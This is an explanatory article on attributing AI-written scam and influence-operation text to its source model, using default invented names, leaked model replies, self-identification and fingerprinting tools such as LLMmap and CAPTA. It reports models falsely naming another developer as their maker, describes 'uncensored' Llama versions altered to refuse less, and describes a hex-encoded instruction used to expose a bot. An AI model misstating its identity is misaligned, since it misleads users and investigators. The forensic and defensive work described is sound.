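# Using Memorized Training Data to Trace AI-Generated Fraud to Its Source

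## What language models memorize and what "source" can mean

Source attribution of AI-generated text means trying to work out which system produced it. This matters in fraud cases because criminals use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write emails to victims, company websites, customer reviews and biographies of invented experts. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace models and their output, cites automated fraud built on generated text as one reason to want such methods.

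An investigator often has little to work with besides the text, because the domain registration hides the owner, the bank account belongs to a recruited stranger, and the emails come from throwaway addresses. A model's training can leave traces in the text, such as copied passages and recurring names and phrases. A marker is a string, name or pattern that one model produces more often than others do. Attribution is a judgment, based on markers and other evidence, about which model, model family or developer produced the text.

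In an invented case, a fake investment-advice site lists "Dr. Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen" on its team page, and its operators have sent victims 60 emails of 80 to 150 words each. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found in *The Ghost Couple* that Claude, Anthropic's model family, has produced both names unusually often. This is a reason to suspect Claude, but its strength depends on how such names get into a model's output and what else could have put them on the page.

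### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In Barolo's example, a model given "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the text is complete.

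Picking the next token is called sampling. The software usually draws at random according to the probabilities, because always taking the most probable token produces repetitive text. A setting called temperature (T) first adjusts the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. A temperature of 0.5 raises "participants" from 1.33 times as probable as "women" to 1.78 times, while a temperature of 2 lowers it to 1.15 times.

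The same prompt gives different text on different runs, so an investigator cannot confirm a suspicion by typing in a likely prompt and waiting for the identical email to appear. Instead, the investigator can estimate the rate at which a model produces a given marker. This is called probing, and it involves running many prompts and counting how often the marker appears.

The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of one half, the passage has a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ and will almost never come out by chance. If each has a probability of 0.99, as is roughly the case for memorization in the strict sense, the passage comes out about 60% of the time.

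The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the billions of numbers that make up its parameters so that the actual next token becomes more probable. Most of the text is web pages. Dolma, one of the few pretraining collections that its makers have published in full, holds three trillion tokens, and 85.3% of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Most companies disclose far less about their data, but they draw on much the same public web, so a passage that one model has learned may well be in competing models too.

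A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it to do so, first on instructions paired with good answers, and then on preferences, meaning judgments about which of several answers is better. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes this process for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. About 40 mostly English-speaking labelers supplied example answers and rankings, OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, and further training pushed the language model toward answers that scored well. Newer methods skip the second model and train directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Each company chooses its own examples and labelers, so one would expect model families to diverge at this stage.

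### Three kinds of trace

Memorization is a model's retention of specific training text. Regurgitation is the visible part of it, output that repeats a passage of training data word for word. People often use the two words too loosely. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that a match between output and training data shows memorization only if the model also gives the passage a higher probability than comparable text it never saw, because a good model can produce ordinary sentences by predicting them.

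They tested this with OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, by giving it the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checking whether it produced the next 10 tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of passages in its training data and 1.84% of passages outside it. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore due to the text being predictable. Ten tokens is seven or eight words, as long as many common phrases in investment emails.

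*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a review, links word-for-word reproduction to passages that occur many times in the training data. Every developer's copy of the web is likely to contain those passages, so finding one in a text is weak evidence of which model wrote it. A long passage from a source that only one developer used would be far better evidence, but it will seldom turn up in an 80-word email. Most of what a model has memorized also never reaches an investigator. Cooper and colleagues found that a model can have memorized a passage, by their test, and still be so unlikely to write it that no realistic number of attempts would produce it.

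The evidence suggests that default names and pet phrases are not memorized. A default name, such as Dr. Vasquez, is one that a model produces again and again when users ask it to invent a person. Stories by current models often feature a lighthouse keeper called Elias, a name that is uncommon in literature and in web data. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that only about 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data of one open model, OLMo 3, contained any of 11 such unusual words, yet those 3.8% had an outsized influence on the stories the model later wrote. Copying would have reproduced the common patterns, but something in post-training amplified rare ones.

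Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the narrowing directly. When they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. Five models from other families most often answered 73, 47, 53, 1 and 42. Jang and colleagues also compared OLMo 2's answers with the requested distribution at successive stages of its training, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. The base model scored 0.236. The score rose to 0.321 after training on instruction examples, 0.411 after preference training, and 0.442 after a last stage that rewards answers that can be verified as correct. Post-training therefore enlarged a tendency that the base model already had.

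A fraudster cannot easily remove such a habit with the temperature setting. In some tests, the leading answer was so far ahead that restoring the requested 70/30 split would have required a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2. An instruction works better, though the model may then favor another answer. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

Phrases behave much like names. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had a base and a post-trained version of Meta's Llama continue the same scientific abstracts. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the post-trained version used it 51.4 times. They then showed people pairs of abstracts, one of which contained many of the words that post-training had boosted, and raters chose that one 52.4% of the time. This preference is tiny, but training applies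 it repeatedly. Preference training is the likely cause of the overuse, but the experiment can't exclude other causes because the two Llama versions also differ in other ways. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the explanation to self-correcting statements ("it's not X, it's Y"), though only by inference from such word studies.

The third kind of trace is general style, meaning sentence length, punctuation, layout, and the choice among small words such as "that" and "which". Its advantage over names and copied passages is that every text has it. Forensic linguists have long used it to identify people, on the assumption that each person has a stable way of writing, an idiolect. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, a review of the field, reports that models left to their defaults drift toward an average of their training text, with more regular grammar than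 people use and fewer of the oddities that identify a human author. Style can still distinguish one model from another. Mikros cites a classifier that told GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o with more than 97% accuracy, although on computer programs, not prose. But anyone can immediately change a model's style by asking for another register or having it imitate a sample.

Only regurgitated passages are memorization in the strict sense. *FictionalQA* (2025) observes that models very often learn facts and styles without memorizing any document that contains them. For fraud emails, the most useful traces are probably the names and phrases, because they occur often enough for an investigator to find and count, and they come from the part of training that differs most between companies.

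### What "source" can mean

"Which AI wrote this?" can have several answers, and they are worth different things to an investigator.

| Level | What an investigator gains |
|---|---|
| AI or human | A reason to look for a model at all |
| Developer (for example Google) | A company to write to |
| Model family (for example Gemini or Gemma) | A good idea of whether that company has any record of the text |
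| Model version | An earliest date for the text, since it cannot be older than the version |
| Account | Prompts, payment details, login addresses, other texts by the same customer |
| Person | Someone to question or charge |

The top row is complicated because people and models edit each other's drafts, so a text may have no single author. Mikros also reports that software for detecting AI text has high false positive rates for people writing in a second language. This is a serious problem for investigating cross-border fraud, where many of the writers will be using one.

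The difference between developer and family matters because one developer's models can run in different places. Google's Gemini runs on Google's machines, but its Gemma models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run them without Google seeing the use. An investigator who correctly traces a scam to Gemma learns something about the fraudster's tools, and also that Google probably has no log of the emails.

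A text's source can also span model families, because developers often train one model on the outputs of another, a practice called distillation. Barolo describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used 800,000 samples from its flagship model to fine-tune (train further) smaller models from the Llama and Qwen families. The parameters of these smaller models derive from Llama or Qwen, but some of the habits in their text come from DeepSeek.

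The wording alone will rarely identify anything more specific than a model's version. Liu and colleagues distinguish marks that a developer embeds in advance, which can be verified with a secret key, from identity inferred afterwards from a text's own features, which they describe as generally probabilistic. Identifying an account or a person requires records. Naming the model family is useful mainly because the investigator then knows whose records to request. A police force or a bank can act on a fairly uncertain identification for this purpose, since a request to the wrong company delays the investigation by some weeks. Telling a court that a particular model wrote a particular email requires much more certainty.

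### Likelihood ratios and rival explanations

The standard measure of the strength of such evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Suppose a marker appears in 20% of the texts that model A writes for some task and in 2% of those that model B writes. For a text with the marker, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.02 = 10, so the marker is ten times as probable if A wrote the text as if B did. For a text without the marker, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.98, or about 0.82, which slightly favors B.

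A ratio of 10 does not make A ten times as likely as B to be the source. If fraudsters used B fifty times as often as A, B would still be the more likely source. Combining the ratio with such background facts is a separate calculation.

The ratio's usefulness also depends on the alternative in its denominator, and model B is only one possible alternative. Any marker has four possible explanations: the suspected model wrote it, another model wrote it, a person copied it, or the prompt supplied it.

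Text that looks like one model's output may have come from another, because models write alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 models, found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, with long stretches word for word the same. Some of that similarity comes from the shared task. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reexamined the study and found that between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt still passed its threshold for similarity. It left open whether the wider effect is real. The cause hardly matters for fraud, because scam emails answer a narrow range of prompts and two models that answer the same prompt will overlap. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) likewise found the names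 Elara and Elias recurring in stories by models from several developers. Distillation can also carry a marker from one model to another. Brzozowski and Chung began their work after "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", an older Claude default name, kept appearing in the output of other models that had trained on Claude's text.

A person may have copied the marker. In the invented case, the operators could have copied their team page from an earlier scam site. In that case, Claude might have invented the names for somebody else and had no part in this fraud. Real people are also called Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, and one of them may be a victim of identity theft.

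The last explanation, that the prompt supplied the marker, is the easiest to overlook because the investigator usually never sees the prompt. Cooper and colleagues told a post-trained OLMo 2 model to repeat passages that appeared in the prompt, 3,000 from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. It reproduced both sets at essentially the same rate, so the matches with its training data were not evidence that it had memorized those passages. Fraudsters also supply text for the model to reuse when they paste in a script, a company description or a list of staff and ask for a fresh email. Suppose that all 60 emails in the invented case carry the signature of Dr. Elena Vasquez. If the operators took the name from their own website and put it in every prompt, any model would have signed the emails that way, so the signatures are no evidence of which model wrote them.

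## Collecting the text and looking for direct leaks

Suppose the investigator in the invented case works in a bank's fraud department. Eleven customers have lost money to the investment-advice site, and together they have kept the 60 emails, some in their inboxes and some only as screenshots. The site's operators could take it down at any moment, so the investigator copies everything before comparing it with models.

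### What to preserve

The investigator should ask customers for the original message files. A forwarded copy loses most of the header, which records when and through which servers the message travelled, and a screenshot doesn't preserve the exact characters. Fraudsters often swap ordinary letters for lookalikes to get past filters. *Loose-lipped neural networks and lazy scammers*, an article on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes a scam page with the words "Crypto.coɱ Ĺogin". Anyone retyping that would probably correct it, and a search for the ordinary spelling would miss the page. It helps to keep both an exact copy and a searchable copy with the lookalikes converted to plain letters.

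For a web page, the investigator needs the source code as well as what the browser displays. On a page imitating the crypto exchange STON.fi, Securelist found a model's apology and request for keywords in the meta tags, which hold a description for search engines. Another page, imitating the crypto network Polygon, had links in its tags to an online service that builds websites from a written description. The second leak is perhaps more useful, because the company behind the service may keep customer records.

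The investigator should also note the time of each capture, since evidence in these cases disappears. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a study by C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined software from two suppliers to scam compounds in Southeast Asia. In December 2025, when the study was nearly finished, one supplier shut down and removed its websites and Telegram channels, though archived copies preserved part of the record.

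More samples help because operators make mistakes only occasionally. Assuming one email in 100 contains a leaked phrase, a set of 60 has a 45% chance of including at least one, and a set of 300 has a 95% chance. But the samples must come from the same operator, and similar wording is poor evidence that they do. *Scam Sites at Scale*, an article by Netcraft, which finds and takes down fraudulent sites, shows two fake investment platforms, "Cleveland Invest" and "Britannic Finance", with nearly the same text. Netcraft believes one scammer used a model to rewrite another scammer's AI-written page, so an investigator who pooled the two might mix the output of two models. Shared payment accounts, domain registrations or sending servers are better grounds for pooling.

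### Separating the model's words from the rest

Scam emails often combine a template, text from a model and a person's edits. *How Those Personalized Generative AI Scam Emails Are Built* (Strauss, 2026), published on a blog that warns writers about fraud, shows an email from a supposed HarperCollins editor who forgot to fill in the template. The sender praises the book's "[specific theme, emotional element, or standout aspect of the book]". She gives her name as "rakiaclarkharpercollins", which looks like a person's or a form's mistake rather than a model's.

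To separate the parts, the investigator compares all the emails. Wording that appears in every email belongs to a template, and wording that changes with the recipient may come from a model or from software that fills slots. The template may be AI-written too. Strauss often sees phrases like "What stood out most" in AI-generated solicitations. But the template counts as one text, however many victims received it. If all 60 emails in the invented case ended with the same 30-word risk notice, the notices would make up 1,800 of roughly 6,900 words, and the investigator should count only 30.

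Differences in wording can also mislead an investigator. Netcraft found phishing emails about lost family photos that contained the line "Certainly! Here are 50 more phrases for a family photo:". It suspects the operators asked ChatGPT for a list of phrases and loaded the whole answer, including the opening line, into a program that picks a phrase at random. If so, dozens of differently worded emails would come from a single reply, and treating them as separate samples would overstate the evidence.

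Strauss's second example is much better material. That scammer had sent the model's whole reply, which classed the target as "Warm / Cooperatively Engaged", placed the exchange in "Phase 3", discussed why the email should not include a payment link yet, and then gave the proposed email. An investigator who receives something like this has the model's unedited draft.

### Leaks that name a tool

The easiest leaks to find are replies that operators paste without reading. Securelist collected many from fake login pages for crypto services. Two pages aimed at users of the exchange KuCoin contained sentences starting "As an AI developed by OpenAI", in which the model declined to supply a login link or to log in itself. Most leaked replies are less specific. The phrase "As an AI language model" shows that someone used a model but not which one, because several model families have produced it. Securelist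 also lists words that models often use, such as "delve", but warns that software can easily replace them.

Netcraft counted 3.95 times as many websites with AI-generated text in August 2024 as in March. It attributed a spike in July to one operator of fake shops, so a few careless people can heavily affect such counts. Copying also makes these leaks harder to interpret. If Britannic Finance had copied a leaked sentence along with the rest of Cleveland Invest's page, the sentence would have identified the model used to write the earlier site.

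Operators sometimes expose their prompts. In March 2026, Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* reported on AutoBait, a network of more than 200 sites built to collect advertising money. Researchers at DoubleVerify, a firm that works on advertising fraud, found the prompts in the sites' JavaScript. In one, the operators told the model to open with "the most sensational or shocking points", and in others they demanded "ultra-literal" headlines and emotion in every paragraph. Axios doesn't name the model, but an investigator with a recovered prompt can run it through each candidate model and compare the results with the published pages. The investigator can also see which words the operator supplied. Without the prompt, both steps involve a lot of guessing.

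Program code can provide stronger evidence of which model was used. Trend Micro, a security company, examined an influence operation whose operator also promoted a crypto token, and found that his Python scripts called Google's Gemini and gave it a role to play. If those scripts produced the texts in question, the investigator can identify the model without studying the texts' style.

C4ADS examined commercial scam software, which is less directly connected to any particular message. KT Smart Translation includes a Gemini chatbot and a role-play chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 and helps scammers pose as professionals. SCRM Champion sends automated replies across 15 platforms and lists a connection to OpenAI, but C4ADS could not learn which models it uses because its code is encrypted. CloudSeven can call more than 20 models and providers, including Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. It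 monitors workers, so those models have little to do with what victims read. Finding such a program on a suspect's computer shows which models the suspect could have used, so it is a good start for a candidate list, the set of models that an investigator will compare.

Translation is another difficulty. KT Smart Translation offers ChatGPT, Google Translate, DeepL and the Korean service Papago. A scammer might write in Chinese with one model's help and send an English version produced by another system. The English wording would then at least partly reflect the translation system.

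### How investigators linked CopyCop to Llama 3

CopyCop is a Russian influence network that publishes AI-written articles on websites posing as news outlets. It is a well-documented case of naming the model family behind deceptive text, mostly using evidence from outside the text.

The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future first found the network through model replies pasted into its articles. The Next Web (2024) reported that one article ended with a note that the translation had a conservative tone "as requested by the user". Another contained a note that the model had left out the cynical tone the prompt asked for. These notes revealed the prompts but did not include the model's name.

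Recorded Future (2025) went further and concluded that the operators were probably running "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 on their own servers. Llama is Meta's family of open-weight models, and uncensored versions have been altered to refuse less. One clue was an article of February 19, 2025 containing a model reply that listed its knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has no information, as January 2023. The other clues concerned John Mark Dougan, a central figure in the operation. In a French television interview, he showed a script with a function called restart_ollama. Ollama is a program for running models on one's own machine. Recorded Future also found a login page for Open WebUI, an interface for such models, on infrastructure tied to him. At a Moscow roundtable in January 2025, Dougan said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models, and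 he mentioned an uncensored Llama. The Washington Post had reported on the self-hosted Llama models in 2024.

Some of these clues support the conclusion better than others. The script and the login page are good evidence of self-hosting, but would fit many open-weight models. The identification of the model as Llama comes mainly from Dougan's own words and the Post's reporting. The cutoff fits only loosely, since Recorded Future gives Llama's as March 2023, though it notes that models' stated cutoffs are often inexact. It then names two likely versions, dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, because they were the most popular uncensored ones on two download sites. This is a reasonable guess, but a less popular version would have left the same traces. Recorded Future also describes the base model as Llama 3 in one place and Llama 3.1 in another.

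The February article appeared two years after its model's stated cutoff. Securelist suggests using cutoffs to estimate when scammers wrote their pages, but a cutoff gives only an earliest date, because operators may keep using old models.

Recorded Future suspects that uncensoring made CopyCop's models worse at following instructions, which would explain why failed replies kept reaching its pages. If so, operators with weak self-hosted models will leak more often than those who pay for the best commercial ones. If the investigator in the invented case found no leaks in the 60 emails or the site's source code, that would be a slight reason to doubt a crude pipeline, but it would do little to narrow the list of models.

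### Why a model's own account can be wrong

A sentence such as "As an AI developed by OpenAI" doesn't prove that an OpenAI model wrote the text, because models are often wrong about who made them. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, asked a range of models to identify themselves. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind, and SOLAR, from another developer, named GPT-3. They think the usual cause is training on text that other models wrote, most often OpenAI's. Such text contains sentences in which the original model names its maker, and the new model learns to repeat them.

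More recent models still misidentify themselves. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models claimed the wrong developer at least some of the time. Five of them claimed to be OpenAI's, four DeepSeek's and four Anthropic's, with some making more than one false claim. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked 25 models to identify themselves ten times each, and only 20 of the 250 answers gave the exact model. Many of the other 230 may have named the right family, so the problem may be smaller for an investigator who only needs to know which company to contact. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, in all ten trials, so an investigator who believed it would contact the wrong company.

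In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models about their identity indirectly, for instance by hiding the question in a story or picture, and pressed evasive models with up to three follow-ups. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from almost zero for GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast to 82% for MiniMax-M2.5. In two model families, the rate fell sharply between successive versions, from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus and from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6. Krishna and Jain connect the errors with distillation, although they did not test any known teacher-student pair. Because their questions were designed to cause mistakes, the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

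Some models reliably name the family they belong to. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The models named the right family in 314 trials, with six confusions or refusals, all by the two OpenAI models. None of the four gave its exact name.

All of these experiments asked models about themselves, whereas the sentences on scam pages were produced when a model declined some other task, so the error rates could differ. Still, the KuCoin pages are a good reason to contact OpenAI first, though they would be weak evidence in court that OpenAI's model wrote them.

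The operator can also supply a false name. Pasquini and colleagues point out that a system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, can tell it to call itself anything. A person could also type the claim without using a model. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, a September 2026 post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, reproduced an email whose sender claimed to be "an autonomous Claude instance" with its own server and a wallet holding $4.75. That may be true, but another model or a person playing a joke could have written the same words. Confirming the claim would require evidence from outside the email, such as the server's logs and the bill for model use.

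### Questioning a live chatbot

If the fraudsters use a chatbot to answer victims, the investigator can choose the questions, which gives far better evidence than a fixed set of emails. LLMmap, a tool Pasquini and colleagues built, identified 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy from eight queries.

They started with about 50 candidate queries and searched for a small set that worked well together. A good query draws different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model, whatever its system prompt or temperature. "Who created you?" improved the final tests even though the answers were often false, because a false answer can be distinctive. Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly called itself Phi. Harmful requests also work, since each model refuses in its own words, and so do messages that mix several languages.

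A small neural network then takes the questions and answers together as input and picks the most likely model. Pasquini and colleagues trained it on simulated applications with 60 system prompts and varying temperatures, so it learned to recognize a model without access to its system prompt. The 95% figure is for closed-set identification, which assumes that the true model is one of the 42. They also built an open-set version that stores a numerical signature for each model, so users can add new models without retraining the network.

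The models in that test are now old. Yan and colleagues, whose paper appeared in November 2026, covered 25 recent ones with a simpler method called CAPTA, which uses multiple-choice questions about preferences. They asked four models 20 times each to choose one African animal from a list of six:

| Model | Zebra | Giraffe | Lion | Elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
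| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 17 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The wording of the question matters a lot. When Yan and colleagues asked for the most iconic symbol of Africa, all four models chose the lion every time.

CAPTA adds one to each of these counts before converting them to probabilities, so an answer that a model has never given is strong evidence against that model but doesn't rule it out. With six options and 20 trials, the estimated probability of "giraffe" is 21/26, or 0.81, for GPT-5.6 Luna and 3/26, or 0.12, for Claude Sonnet 5. One "giraffe" therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 7 in favor of GPT-5.6 Luna. If the answers are independent, their ratios multiply, so three answers with a ratio of 7 would give a combined ratio of 343.

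With ten questions and 50 reference answers per question, CAPTA picked the right model 99.0% of the time. Most of its errors confused closely related models. It mistook Grok 4.5 for Grok 4.6 in 6.0% of trials, for example. Yan and colleagues also tested seven models inside four widely used agent programs, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and reached 99.7% accuracy with 30 answers.

CAPTA is designed for websites that want to know which model is behind a visiting agent. A scam chatbot, by contrast, is set up to keep a persona, and a person may be reading along. A question about a favorite animal would fit into a friendly chat more easily than a request for bomb-making instructions. Pasquini and colleagues say that anyone using LLMmap should have the explicit permission of the application's owner. Fraudsters won't give it, so a bank or a police force needs another legal basis. Questioning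 can also alert the operators, which is another reason to save the site and the emails first. The result applies only to the model that is answering now, which may not be the one that wrote last year's emails.

Scripted replies are a further obstacle. *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* (2026), by the security company Malwarebytes, describes how the developer Álvaro Martínez Majado questioned accounts that promoted paid adult pages. One account followed his instruction, written in hexadecimal code, to reply with the word "Pineapple". He asked another for exactly 12 characters and got "Imnotabotfr", which has 11, and the account then seemed to notice its mistake. But different accounts also sent identical replies, which suggests that scripts handled the routine parts and a model handled the rest. Malwarebytes says the evidence "does not identify a model, a provider,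 or the people behind the accounts". A fingerprinting test on such an account would have to discard the scripted replies, because the model didn't generate them.

In *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam*, the neuroscientist Russ Poldrack (2026) describes a scam that targeted him in October 2026. It began with an email praising his book, supposedly from the author David Epstein, and several friendly exchanges followed. Epstein's office confirmed that the emails were fake and said that many other authors had received similar ones. Poldrack showed the conversation to Claude, which pointed out that every reply had the same structure: flattery, his own points repeated one by one, a single question, and an assurance that he didn't need to write much. It also pointed out that the first email read like the book's back cover. Claude added, "None of this is proof", and guessed that the sender was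 either a model or a person using one to write everything.

When Poldrack asked for ways to test this, Claude suggested praising a chapter that Epstein never wrote, requesting a limerick, and switching to Dutch. Poldrack instead asked whether he could do anything for the sender. That was a sensible way to find out the scam's purpose, but none of these tests would have identified the model. The emails to the other authors would be more useful for that. The phrases from the back cover probably came from the prompt and would differ from author to author, so the wording the emails still shared would be the part to compare with candidate models.

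## Using invented names as markers

A fake company needs staff, and a model asked to write its team page will usually invent them. Names are therefore among the few markers an investigator can expect on almost any fraudulent company site. The name Elena Vasquez has already appeared in real cases. In August 2026, 404 Media's *Company Offering ‘100% Human-Written, Never AI’ Medical Research Is Entirely AI* exposed Research Gold, a business that sold literature reviews to medical researchers and listed "Dr. Elena Vasquez" on its site as founder and lead methodologist.

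An influence operation used the name too. In January 2026, a website that fact-checkers link to a spam operation in Vietnam published a false story about Alex Pretti, a nurse whom federal agents had killed in Minneapolis. The story quoted a "Dr. Elena Vasquez" as the director of a hospital that it claimed had fired him. In *Fact Check*, an article for the site Lead Stories, Malashenko (2026) established that Pretti had worked at a different hospital and had not lost his job. She could not find the story's hospital in Minnesota on Google Maps.

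### Checking that the person does not exist

An investigator has to find out whether a name belongs to a real person before treating it as a marker. 404 Media's reporter searched for all eight people on Research Gold's main team page and found no career or publications that matched their biographies. Their portraits were plainly AI-generated. But another part of the site listed real methodologists, whose photographs the company had taken from LinkedIn, in one case with the "#opentowork" banner still visible. One of them, Jenny Berrio, said she had no relationship with the company and had never agreed to appear there. Her name came from LinkedIn, so it is not evidence about any model. An investigator who had checked only one or two people could easily have missed that the site mixed real people with apparently invented ones.

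Brzozowski and Chung use a similar test. Real people are called Elena Vasquez, so they looked for someone of that name in the stated field at the stated institution. They also used portraits. The staff photographs on one Toronto therapy clinic's site loaded directly from Unsplash, a free stock photo library, and they traced the images to their source pages.

The check is easiest when the fraudster attaches an invented person to a real organization. Richman (2026), in *‘News’ Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers*, described a site that had quoted five experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, within two months. Richman, who writes for the foundation, confirmed that it employs none of them. One of the five was "Sarah Chen", a name that Claude Haiku 4.5 produced in 13% of answers in Brzozowski and Chung's tests, though a person could also invent it without a model.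 The tests did not track the other four names. Investigators will usually face this gap, because published rates exist for only a handful of names.

### What the probes of Claude, GPT and Gemini found

Brzozowski and Chung first collected names from the models and then searched for them online. They wrote three sets of 30 prompts. The first set asks for one fictional expert, for example through a marine biologist's biography or just a researcher's name and field. The second asks for two people, for example on the "about us" page of a research lab with two directors, and the third asks for three. In March and May 2026 they sent these prompts to nine Claude versions, a range of GPT versions and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at a temperature of 1.0. A program then extracted every name after "Dr." and every two adjacent capitalized words. The second rule also catches phrases like "Climate Research", so they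 checked the lists by hand.

For Claude, the results were as follows, in order of release. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are separate lines within the family.

| Claude version | "Elena Vasquez" when asked for one expert | Both Vasquez and "Marcus Chen" when asked for two |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 66% | 23% |
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | 30% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 16% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 6% | 10% |
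| Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 30% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was even more predictable. When asked for one expert, it answered "Aris Thorne" 93% of the time, and 37% of its pairs were Thorne and "Lena Petrova". GPT's most common name was "Elara Voss", at 23% in the version that used it most, and the name paired with it varied. Only five GPT versions received the prompts for pairs, so that last finding rests on less evidence than the results for Claude.

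Each percentage comes from only 30 answers. Sonnet 4's 66% is 20 answers out of 30, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 81%. Brzozowski and Chung give this rate as 66%, 67% and 73% in different places. The first two are the same fraction rounded differently, but 73% would be 22 answers, and they don't explain the discrepancy. The difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 is still far too large to be luck, but the gap between 6% and 10% amounts to one answer.

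Vasquez and Chen appear together about twice as often as chance would produce, so the claim that they do so far more often than chance is only partly right. In Sonnet 4's answers to the pair prompts, Vasquez appeared 18 times and Chen 9 times. If the two names were independent, about 5.4 answers would contain both, and 7 did. Over all nine versions, the expected number is about 13 and the actual number is 26. Some of this difference may be due to the prompts, since a prompt that draws out full names draws out both. An investigator should therefore measure how often a model produces the pair instead of multiplying the two separate rates.

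A more serious gap is the missing data on other model families. Brzozowski and Chung tracked all their target names in every model, but their tables give Vasquez's rate only for Claude. Her name is strong evidence for Claude if GPT and Gemini never produce it, but much weaker evidence if they produce it in 5% of answers. Even if a model never produced the name in 30 answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 10%. There is already reason to doubt Marcus Chen as a marker, because people who ask ChatGPT to invent a software developer often get that name too, according to 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*.

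### Searching for the names online

Brzozowski and Chung searched Google for the models' favorite names. Of the 515 pages they collected for the Claude names, 460 (89%) had both Vasquez and Chen in the title or description, but this mainly reflects the search terms, since most of the searches asked for both names. The pages include a volcano site whose new team page introduces Vasquez and Chen as volcanologists, a reasoning course with Vasquez, Chen and "Dr. Amara Okonkwo" as its faculty, and a cybersecurity company that lists both names among its satisfied customers. Okonkwo is a variant of the third member of Claude's usual trio. Opus 4 produced the full trio in 20% of its answers to the prompts for three experts, and Sonnet 4 never did, so a third name on a page can sometimes distinguish two versions that share the first two.

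Some of the pages suggest that operators could end up with such names on a team page without using a model themselves. A ready-made testimonial block in the marketplace of Framer, a website builder, has placeholder reviewers who include Elena Vasquez, Victoria Chen and Marcus Reynolds. Anyone who installs the block and forgets to replace these names publishes them. In the invented case, the investigator should therefore check the site's source code for signs of a purchased template before connecting the names on the team page with Claude.

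The largest find was on Zenodo, a free repository that CERN, the European physics laboratory, runs for research papers. Zenodo gives every upload a DOI, a permanent identifier that catalogs of research rely on. Brzozowski and Chung searched it for two journals that do not exist and found 1,655 papers. The uploaders had entered publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but DataCite, the organization that registers the DOIs, had recorded 99% of them in March and April 2026. Since uploaders cannot alter DataCite's timestamps, the backdating is beyond dispute. (The monthly figures, 991 and 666, add up to two more than the total, which changes nothing.)

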